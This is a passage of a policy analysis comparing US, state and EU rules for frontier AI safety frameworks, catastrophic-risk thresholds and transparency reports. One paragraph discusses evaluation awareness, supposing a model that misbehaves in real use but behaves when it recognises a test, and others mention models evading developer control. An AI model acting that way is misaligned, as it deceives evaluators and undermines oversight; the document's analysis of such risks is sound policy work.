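At least once a year, the company must review its framework and update it if it sees fit. Within 30 days of making a material modification, meaning a significant change, it must publish a justification. A developer could therefore weaken a safeguard on 1 March, release a model under the weaker rule on 2 March and publish its justification on 31 March. Section 4 gives the government no power to reject the justification. It also sets no deadline for publishing the revised framework, whereas SB 53 requires companies to publish both within 30 days. Congress could instead require both documents 30 days before a weakening takes effect, with an exception for urgent security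 fixes, and this would burden a careful company very little.

Another provision could make the whole duty stricter by requiring the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. These must cover every item in the list, and the Under Secretary must review them each year. The statute's wording would let the Under Secretary require little more than a paragraph on each subject, or specify which attackers a security plan must withstand.

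### How California and the EU write the same duty

Besides mitigation, the one subject on SB 53's list that the federal list lacks is how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The federal bill deals with internal use partly through separate reports to the government.

*Simple summary of AI Safety laws* points out that the EU's AI Act requires model evaluation and risk assessment but does not strictly require a similar framework. The EU's framework comes from the safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI has signed the code.

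| Subject | FRONTIER Act (July) | California SB 53 | EU Code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company chooses, in measurable terms |
| Mitigation | No separate item | Separate item | Detailed commitments |
| Weight security | Company describes its protections | Company describes its protections, including against insiders | Company sets a security goal; listed protections or equivalents |
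| Condition for going ahead | Only what the company writes | Only what the company writes | Company must judge the risks acceptable |
| Regular review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |
| After a significant change | Justification within 30 days | New text and justification within 30 days | Dated log of changes; full text to the EU's AI Office |

The Code is the most prescriptive of the three on protecting model weights. Its listed protections include keeping a register of the devices that store the weights and encrypting them in storage and in transit. A signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same purpose. This gives inspectors specific measures to check while letting developers use other methods, but the AI Office needs someone who can judge whether a substitute is as good. The Code is weaker on public disclosure, since a signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework,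 and only where that helps to assess or reduce risk.

### The quality of published frameworks

At least twelve companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by independent experts. Most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. The reviewers found that risk thresholds are often implicit. Companies show how much risk they will tolerate when they restrict access or delay a release, and they seldom tie these decisions to measurable evidence of harm. If a statute requires thresholds, companies will set them, but they can comply by using a phrase such as "meaningful help", which two testers may apply quite differently.

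*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the most detailed comparison, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost all the companies failed to state a numerical risk tolerance, to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks. The researchers calculated that a company could score 52% by adopting the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks.

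The 52% figure is probably more useful to a regulator than the low scores. The scores depend on the researchers' criteria, which come from industries with longer records of accidents, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. But the gap between 35% and 52% means a government could demand considerably more than any single company has promised while requiring only practices that at least one company has already adopted.

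The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the effectiveness of frameworks as uncertain. Outside assessments of whether developers follow them are limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and there is no standardised external audit.

### Whether companies keep their commitments

Most of the evidence on how AI companies behave comes from public promises and disputes over them. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies' public record against promises made from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those zeros may reflect secrecy, since a company has good reason not to describe its defences. A regulator who relies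 on published plans will also have trouble telling whether a company has neglected its defences or is keeping them secret.

Some companies have missed their own deadlines. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but did not produce it until August. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a model card. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the promises it made at Seoul, while Google said it was meeting its commitments.

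Companies have also loosened their commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. In May, shortly before a stronger security standard took effect for a new model, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered some employees with access to the systems that process weights. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that pausing would do little good if competitors continued.

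A company can revise its safety framework without breaching it, and a framework that never changed would soon be useless. But OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's decision on pausing both depended on what competitors might do. A company cannot remove this competitive pressure through its own plan, however sincere it is. A rule that binds every developer in the market can at least reduce the pressure, though American law would have less effect on a Chinese competitor.

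Vague wording makes breaches hard to prove. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as "High" for cyber capability, and the group argued that OpenAI had omitted safeguards that its framework required against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only when a model also had long-range autonomy, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. When a law holds a company to its own framework, the company can benefit from having worded it unclearly. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a statute could require them to treat safety frameworks the same way.

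### Standards written by government

Stricter enforcement would not help if the plan itself is weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks, because it considers them unimportant, and still comply with California's SB 53. The group contrasted the law with the version of New York's RAISE Act that required "reasonable" safety protocols, but later amendments to that act have removed much of the difference. Fear of public embarrassment would probably deter a large company from publishing such a framework, but it is less likely to deter one from publishing a long, careful framework with a lax threshold.

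The SAFE AI Act's discussion draft, which its sponsors released on 2 December 2026 according to Targeted News Service, would keep company frameworks alongside government-set standards. Hashim and colleagues report that it is also the first of the federal proposals to deal directly with the pace of AI development. Under the draft, CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development.

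The concern behind these powers is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. AI might then improve faster than either the company or the government can test it. Ziosi and her co-authors, who defend California's approach, also list this among the problems the state still has to address.

A limit on capability growth needs a measure of capability. CAISI might use the length of the programming tasks a model can reliably complete, and bar a company from building a successor that handles tasks more than twice as long until evaluators have examined the current model. But developers discover much of what a model can do by training it, so a company might not know it has exceeded the limit until after it has done so. Small test runs and checks during training would give some warning.

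A limit on inputs avoids this problem, because a company knows beforehand how much computing it plans to use. But better algorithms weaken the limit. Suppose a company may only double its training compute each year, while algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, the rate Reason Foundation cited. Effective compute then grows by 2 × 2^(12/16), or about 3.4 times a year. If automated research shortened the doubling time to four months, the same limit would allow growth of 2 × 2^3, or 16 times a year. An input limit therefore allows faster growth as self-improvement speeds up, unless it also covers the computing that AI systems use to do research.

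Human oversight rules apply to the research process. CAISI could require a person to approve every large training run and to review the changes that AI systems make to training code. A company could easily meet such a rule without careful review. An engineer who approves 500 changes in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. To make sure the review is meaningful, the agency could replace this prescriptive duty with a performance-based one, in which someone plants known errors among the changes and reviewers must catch a set share of them.

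Other proposals for government standards are less novel. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would keep company frameworks but have a regulator define what counts as adequate. Each framework would have to cover offensive cyber capability, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, autonomy (including loss of control), and weapons such as chemical and biological agents. For each area, the developer would explain why its tests are sufficient and state its thresholds as model behaviour or test results. The regulator would periodically update the minimum requirements, drawing on the best company practice, and could never allow lower safety margins than before.

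The one-way rule would stop companies from weakening their safety commitments, as they have in the past. But it could discourage them from showing which safeguards they can implement, because a voluntary safeguard that works may become compulsory at the next review. A leading company might accept this willingly if its rivals would find the safeguard harder to adopt.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper, proposes a common hazard scale. Within six months, federal agencies would define and publish levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires, on the model of the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A common scale would let outsiders compare companies, which is hard when each company invents its own levels. The analogy with laboratories is imperfect, because a laboratory usually knows which organism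 it is handling, while a developer has to find out what its model can do, and those capabilities can change when users connect the model to new tools.

### The argument over knowledge

In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories based their case for government standards largely on distrust of AI companies. They cited that summer's incidents involving multiple AI agents, whistleblower accounts, and past experience with technology companies that set their own safety rules. They also complained that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies followed best practices or even their own commitments. The signatories ranged from the Future of Life Institute to the Institute for Family Studies, and included Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. In a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs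 made the same argument for the SAFE AI Act, saying that "no industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception."

Part of this argument supports outside checks more than government authorship. If nobody can tell whether companies keep their commitments, an inspector would help whether companies or the government wrote them. The conflict of interest is the stronger reason for government standards. A company saves money by setting itself a lax threshold, and an auditor who confirms that the company met it does not remove that incentive.

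Defenders of company plans reply that regulators do not know enough to write good rules. Ziosi and her co-authors make a version of this argument for letting companies design their own risk management. Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees in its blueprint that developers have the deepest technical expertise, but says developers can advise on a standard without writing it.

That division may be hard to maintain. Commenting on another proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that recursive self-improvement, loss of control and even weapons capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. The proposal left CAISI to develop these methods later with the firms it would evaluate. If the agency depends on those firms for its tests, it may issue rules that the firms effectively wrote.

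Companies, like governments, lack clear methods for linking capabilities to risk levels. A developer that doesn't know how much danger a test score implies won't find out by choosing the threshold itself. This gap in knowledge supports rules that are easy to revise, but it is a poor reason to let companies write them.

Who knows most also depends on the duty. Intelligence agencies probably know more than any AI company about how foreign states steal secrets, and the national laboratories know more about which steps in making a nuclear weapon are difficult. AI companies know more about whether a particular safeguard works on a particular model.

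The objection that fixed rules age quickly applies most strongly to prescriptive rules. Many organisations once made their staff change passwords every few months. In 2017 the National Institute of Standards and Technology advised against routine changes, partly because people responded by choosing weaker passwords, but organisations with the old rule in their contracts and policies could not drop it at once. A performance-based rule lasts longer because companies can change how they meet it. It can also become stricter without anyone amending it. If attackers can rent capable AI agents, a team with $1 million is more dangerous than when Nevo and colleagues described it, and a company required to stop such a team has to improve its defences.

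A statute can combine both forms. The government could specify which attackers companies must secure model weights against, the thresholds for weapons capabilities and the minimum level of human oversight, and each company could choose and publish the safeguards that meet those requirements. Where no reliable test exists yet, as with loss of control, a company plan is probably the best a legislature can require for now, and the statute could empower an agency to replace the plan with a government requirement once there is a test.

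## Setting how much risk is acceptable

Any government that sets safety thresholds for AI models has to decide how much danger it will tolerate, because a model that helps biologists and programmers will also be somewhat useful to attackers. American laws on frontier AI specify how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but they set no limit on how likely such a harm can be.

### The definition of catastrophic risk

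The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. California uses the same thresholds. The casualty and property thresholds are roughly consistent with each other. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023, and at about that value, $1 billion is equivalent to 77 deaths.

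The harm must also result from one of the causes the federal bill lists. The model may have given someone help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It may have carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or done something on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may have evaded the control of its developer or user. California's SB 53 has nearly the same list but leaves out help with cyber weapons, so it probably would not cover harm from destructive software that a model helped a criminal gang write, although the federal bill would.

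The bill excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also excludes information that people can find in "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by saying that a rival's model gives the same answer. But much of the danger comes from a model's ability to collect scattered public facts, put them in order and correct a beginner's mistakes. A court would have to decide whether a working set of instructions is substantially similar to the same facts spread across forty papers.

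The definition sets no probability threshold for a "material" risk. One developer could count a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly epidemic as material while another dismissed it, and both could defend their reading. The definition also puts 51 deaths and five million deaths in the same category.

### Harms outside the definition

Many harms that people associate with AI fall outside these terms. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal law was similarly narrow. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that it left out privacy, discrimination, fraud, job losses and harm to consumers. Khan considers the narrow focus defensible, because catastrophes would cause the worst losses, but also convenient for developers, because it shifts much of the burden to government.

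The single-incident rule leaves out some very large losses. If a model helps thirty attackers who each kill five people, it contributes to 150 deaths, but no single attack is large enough to count as a catastrophe under the bill. Automated fraud that takes $500 from each of three million people costs $1.5 billion, but the bill does not define "incident", so this could be one incident or three million. Suicides that follow long conversations with a chatbot don't meet the size threshold, and their cause is not on the bill's list. A bombing that killed sixty people with ordinary explosives would also fall outside the definition if a human attacker used the model only for advice.

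Property includes intangible property, such as data, but not the lost value of shares. It is less clear whether it includes lost income. A cyberattack that closed the country's ports for a week might cost businesses several billion dollars in sales while damaging little that a court would call property. Drafters could cover attacks on infrastructure by adding economic loss to the definition, without bringing in the everyday harms that other laws already address.

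### Four tests of acceptable risk

The FRONTIER Act defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this as the benchmark for independent verifiers. Only very large developers have to hire a verifier, so verifiers don't apply the test to other developers.

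Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard and avoiding fixed rules that new technology would make outdated. But two verifiers could apply this standard to the same model and reach opposite conclusions, because the definition does not specify whose benefits count or how to value a death. The people who benefit may also differ from the people at risk. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems would weigh the benefits against the risks themselves. King notes that verifiers report their own judgement to the government every six months, which answers part of this objection, but the company still makes the initial decision to release.

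Regulators in other industries have found it hard to weigh benefits against risks systematically. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed several industries and found that most regulators had copied their limits from elsewhere. Maritime regulators were an exception, but they measured benefits by company revenue, which would miss most of the value of a scientific discovery. In the 1990s Congress rebuilt the US pipeline safety programme to give more weight to formal cost-benefit analysis. Gosman (2018) found that the reform had not produced the better decisions its advocates predicted.

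A *numerical ceiling* sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, whatever the benefits. It protects people who gain nothing from an activity, and a company cannot get around it by forecasting larger benefits. But it may lead a regulator to forbid something that would have saved lives overall. Libus, a lawyer at Van Ness Feldman, argues, for example, that the US nuclear regulator tries to eliminate even remote risks and fails to account for the benefits of advanced reactors.

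British safety law requires companies to reduce risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). A company must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. Koessler and colleagues report that critics call the test vague and say it discourages innovation. Many regulators therefore combine it with two numerical limits. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable regardless of cost, risks below the lower limit need no further work, and ALARP applies in between. The UK Ministry of Defence guidance *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* likewise requires a project both to meet its tolerability criteria and to reach ALARP. In AI, it is hard to know what is practicable because few safeguards have a long record.

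Some European transport rules require a new system to be *no worse* than the existing ones. AI companies use a related idea called *marginal risk*, the difference in risk between a model and some baseline. This makes sense for cyberattacks and other dangers that existed before AI, since a developer should not be held responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies choose different baselines. Some compare a model with human performance, others with their own previous model or a competitor's. If a company compares each model with its previous one and allows a 10% increase in risk each time, the tenth successor could be 2.6 times as risky as the original (1.1^10).

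The EU's Code of Practice lets companies choose their own thresholds and tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must set the thresholds in advance so that they cannot relax their standards just before a release. According to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, this commitment applies to decisions about developing and using a model as well as selling it. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' own thresholds often lack a safety margin. The Code requires one, to allow for testing errors and failed safeguards.

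### Numerical targets in other industries

| Activity | Target or limit |
|---|---|
| US airliner design | 10^-9 per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition |
| US nuclear power | Core damage: 10^-4 per reactor-year; large early release of radiation: 10^-5 |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public: unacceptable above 10^-4 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 10^-6 |
| Dams of the US Bureau of Reclamation | Failure: 10^-4 a year; expected deaths: 0.001 a year |
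| UK transport of dangerous substances | Accident killing 1,000: unacceptable at 10^-4 a year, acceptable at 10^-6 |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Accident killing 1,000: unacceptable at 10^-9 a year, acceptable at 10^-11 |

The aviation figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration circular. Engineers started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, so the engineers allowed one accident per ten million flight hours from all such failures combined. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them. The figure is therefore a limit for each type of failure, not for the whole aircraft.

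The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on the public's existing risks. Under these goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, with a similar goal for cancer. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allows an extra annual risk of 5 in 10 million. Analysts cannot easily calculate deaths outside the plant, so the commission's staff mostly use benchmarks for core damage and large releases of radioactive material.

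The Bureau of Reclamation's 2011 dam guidelines tie the acceptable probability of failure to the number of people at risk. A dam whose failure would kill 1,000 people reaches 0.001 expected deaths a year at an annual failure probability of one in a million. Above that level, the case for repairs becomes stronger, but the Bureau does not have to close the dam. Swiss and British regulators accept very different probabilities for accidents that kill 1,000 people, so a legislature would have no single established number to copy for AI.

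### A worked comparison

For example, a model might bring $500 billion in benefits in its first year and have a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people in that year. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000. At $13 million per life, the expected loss is $13 billion, so the model easily passes the benefit test. It would still pass with a 38% chance of disaster, because 100,000 deaths are valued at $1.3 trillion and 38% of that is just under $500 billion.

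The same model would exceed any ceiling close to those in the table. It would cause a million times as many expected deaths as the dam guideline allows. Its chance of causing a disaster is 100 times the US benchmark for core damage, an event that might kill nobody. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year at the full allowance of 10^-7 per flight hour has a 0.03% annual chance of a catastrophic system failure. The model's chance of causing a disaster is about 33 times higher, and the disaster would kill as many people as several hundred full airliners carry.

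A defender of the benefit test could reply that $500 billion is worth about 38,000 lives at the same value per life. If the benefits were mostly medical, a ceiling that blocked the model would sacrifice 38,000 people to protect 1,000. This is a serious argument, but it assumes the only alternative is no model. Suppose a short delay would produce a version with benefits of $490 billion and a 0.01% chance of the same disaster. The expected loss would fall to $130 million, and society would be nearly $3 billion better off than with the original. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would compare the two versions and favor the safer one. The FRONTIER Act's definition only requires benefits to exceed risks, so both would pass.

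ALARP would at least require the developer to look for such improvements. A safeguard that costs $5 billion and halves the chance of disaster removes $6.5 billion of expected loss, so the developer would have to adopt it. The developer might have to adopt the same safeguard even if it cost $20 billion, because a cost about three times the benefit is not necessarily grossly disproportionate.

The no-worse test compares a new model with those already on sale, so a model with a 1% annual risk of disaster passes if a rival's model carries the same risk. With ten such models in use, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, if the risks are independent. Numerical ceilings that apply only to individual models also let the total risk grow as models are added. A regulator could set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers, but each company's share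 would then shrink whenever a competitor entered the market.

### How well anyone can estimate the risk

All these tests except the numerical ceiling can work, though badly, with only a vague sense of the risk. A ceiling of one in a million is of little use unless someone can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues concluded that nobody could do this reliably for AI. They recommended that companies set limits on risk, use them to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and base most decisions on those capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

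Companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds without first setting a limit on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* advises one company to state a maximum probability and severity for each type of risk. Crossing a capability threshold shows that a harm is possible. Its likelihood also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well their targets can defend themselves, so a model can become more dangerous even if the model itself doesn't change.

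Researchers try to fill this gap with *risk models*, which break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. Nuclear engineers first did this on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Jackson, Raman and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, and their paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains why the method fits AI poorly. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor may fail, but a general-purpose AI model works in open-ended settings and its abilities can change quickly. The harm it causes also depends on how people use it.

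Small errors in the estimate for each step compound in such a model. If a hypothetical attack has five steps and an unaided beginner completes each one 30% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If AI help raises the success rate for each step to 50%, the overall rate rises to 3.1%, about thirteen times higher. But if the true rate for each step with AI help could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1% to 7.8%.

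The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. If every attacker who manages one step also manages all the others, the attack succeeds 50% of the time, sixteen times the original estimate. Most current risk models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. The assumption is difficult to drop because a model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be related.

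The numbers for each step come largely from expert judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes one of the most developed attempts, in which experts estimated how an AI model's score on hacking tests would change an attacker's chances of success. No verifiable data connect the scores to real attacks. Suitable experts were so scarce that the researchers used a human panel for only one risk model, which covered ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, and had AI systems simulate the experts for the rest. The researchers also found extreme outcomes hard to estimate intuitively, which is a considerable drawback for a law about catastrophes.

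Experts also have predictable biases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that they may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure, and recommends Bayesian methods, which start from an expert's estimate and adjust it as evidence arrives. This works well for frequent events, but a lack of catastrophes is weak evidence that they are unlikely. Showing from that record alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a catastrophe is below 10^-4 a year would take about 30,000 years without one. Nuclear engineers instead count failures of pumps and valves, which are common enough to measure, but AI developers have no comparable list of parts.

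Tests of an AI model are less reliable if the model can recognise them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Evaluators will then see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of tests, a fivefold underestimate. They cannot correct for this without knowing how often the model recognised the test, and the model's output may not reveal this.

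A *safety case* organizes such evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, so a reviewer can see which conclusion depends on which test. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases lose value when risks are numerous or hard to model, and may then create a false sense of safety. Safety cases are probably most useful for narrow claims, such as that a model lacks the ability to help with a certain weapon, and least useful for showing that there are no other risks.

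### The case for numerical targets despite uncertainty

A company that releases a model accepts some probability of disaster, even if it never states the number. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance opens this choice to debate and prevents the company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Measuring different risks on a common scale also helps a developer decide where to spend money on safety. Without such a scale, it may guard heavily against a small biological risk and neglect a larger cyber risk.

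Rough estimates are often good enough. If the 1% in the worked example were a hundred times too high, the model's risk would still be 10,000 times the dam guideline. Precision matters only when the estimate is close to the limit, or when a developer wants to prove that its model's risk is well below it.

In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary because outside reviewers had found that the study greatly understated its own uncertainty. The commission still adopted numerical safety goals in 1986, but it used them mainly to judge whether the industry needed new rules, not to pass or fail individual plants. Worldwide, at least five power reactors have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. That is about 2.5 × 10^-4 per reactor-year, more than twice the American benchmark for core damage.

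The strongest objection to a risk limit is that a company will produce an estimate just below it. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each step of an attack, so that none of them can steer the total. A government could also make its own estimates, using intelligence about attackers that companies lack. Even with both measures, an honest developer could not currently prove that its model meets a limit as strict as one in a million. A law that required such proof before release would amount to a ban on frontier models.

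A more workable law would have the government set a ceiling on the risk of the largest harms and use it to choose capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. Developers would also have to adopt any practicable safeguard when the risk was below the ceiling, and they could weigh benefits against risk only in that case. Each developer could report its risk estimate as a range and base its decisions on the upper end. A company whose estimates ran from one in a million to one in a hundred would have to plan for one in a hundred, which would give it a reason to pay for research that narrowed the range.

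## Deciding what developers must disclose, to whom and when

A limit on risk is hard to enforce if only the developer knows how its model performed in testing. Laws on frontier AI therefore require developers to share some of what they find, mainly by publishing a transparency report with each new model. Drafters have to decide what everyone should see, what only the government should see, and whether outside researchers should see more than the public.

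### Three audiences

Public disclosure lets customers compare products and lets journalists and watchdog groups check whether a company keeps its promises. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework only because OpenAI had published it. Public statements also create legal risk for companies, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. But few readers can check technical claims, and competitors and would-be attackers can also read what a company publishes.

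A regulator can keep secrets, compare confidential results from several companies and combine them with intelligence about attackers. But if the regulator ignores a worrying report, nobody outside government is likely to find out.

Independent researchers can repeat a company's tests and look for problems it missed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to confidential data if national authorities have approved them as independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. The state laws on frontier AI create no such right. The outsiders who see confidential material under the Illinois law or the FRONTIER Act are auditors and verifiers whom the developer hires to judge its practices.

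### The contents of a transparency report

California, New York and Illinois require almost the same report. California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) requires every frontier developer to disclose its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would appear in an ordinary product announcement. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to follow their safety framework.

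The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeats this list. So does the Illinois law, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the other two states do not require this.

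Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that similar disclosures under the EU's AI Act go directly to regulators. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a report on each model, including their reasons for judging its risks acceptable. They have to publish at most a summary of the report, as with their frameworks.

| Subject | California and New York | Illinois | EU Code | FRONTIER Act (July) |
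|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Public | Public | To the AI Office | Public |
| Risk assessment results | Public summary, large developers only | Same, machine-readable | Detailed, to the AI Office | Public |
| Outside assessors | Extent of involvement | Extent of involvement | Any reports they wrote, or reasons for not using them | Involvement |
| Changes since the last version | No item | No item | Log of changes when the company updates its report | No item in the sponsor's summary |

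The federal column is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office and a summary by PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation. Trahan's office also lists the model's capabilities, which the state laws do not mention separately.

A weakness in the state laws is that they require a new report for a substantially modified model but don't require the developer to explain what it modified. If the developer has also changed its tests, readers comparing the old and new reports cannot tell whether the model became more dangerous or the test became easier. A statute could require the developer to run at least some of the old tests on the new model and publish both sets of results.

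### When the duty to publish begins

All three states require the report before or at deployment. That is early enough for a customer deciding whether to use the model, but a researcher will usually spot flaws in the testing only after release. The EU Code can be even looser, letting a signatory deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report at once and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith.

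New York's definition of deployment excludes access that a developer gives a third party for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model. This sensibly lets a company send an unfinished model to a testing laboratory, but a company might also describe a free preview with a million users as an evaluation. Drafters could prevent this by limiting the exclusion to named testers under contract.

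It is also unclear how much a model must change before it needs a new report. California lets each large developer explain in its framework how it decides, while the July federal bill would have the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set criteria. Suppose a developer decides that a 10% rise in a dangerous-capability score requires a new report, and then releases six updates that each raise the score by 8%. The score ends up 59% higher (1.08^6), but none of the updates required a report. Comparing each update with the last version the developer reported on, instead of the last version it released, would solve this.

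### Models in internal use

A developer need not publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, so the public may learn nothing about the model for months. Large developers must instead send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If a company starts using a model the day after it files a summary, the state may not hear of the model until the next one. The wording also gives companies a weak incentive to assess less, since a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. A company's framework must explain how it assesses internal use, but the company decides how often.

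California also lets a developer replace the quarterly schedule with any other "reasonable" one by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the state office must agree to the change. New York's rule is better because the companies with the most to report have the most reason to prefer a slow schedule.

New York intended to exempt these summaries from its public records law, but the exemption refers to reports under section 1421 of the act, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, and the legislature could easily correct it. Keeping details of an unreleased model confidential is reasonable, but it is harder to justify concealing the fact that a company is using a model it considers dangerous. A statute could require companies to publish that fact.

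### Redaction

The three state laws let a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the full text for five years. The July federal bill adds "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the grounds for redaction. A company has good reason to hide exactly how a filter detects dangerous requests, but it could also use this ground to hide that it has no filter for a particular danger.

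These rules do not apply to information a company leaves out of its report. Since the law requires only summaries, a developer can omit an unfavorable test result instead of redacting it, and so avoid having to justify the redaction or keep an unredacted copy. This is probably a larger gap than any of the permitted grounds for redaction. A legislature could close it by requiring the company to list every test it ran for catastrophic risk, even if it may withhold some of the results, and to keep the underlying records.

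Five years may also be too short. A company that redacts a report in January 2027 could destroy the full text in January 2032, even if it still offers the model in 2033. Illinois has a better rule for audit reports, which large developers must keep for as long as the model is deployed and for five years after that.

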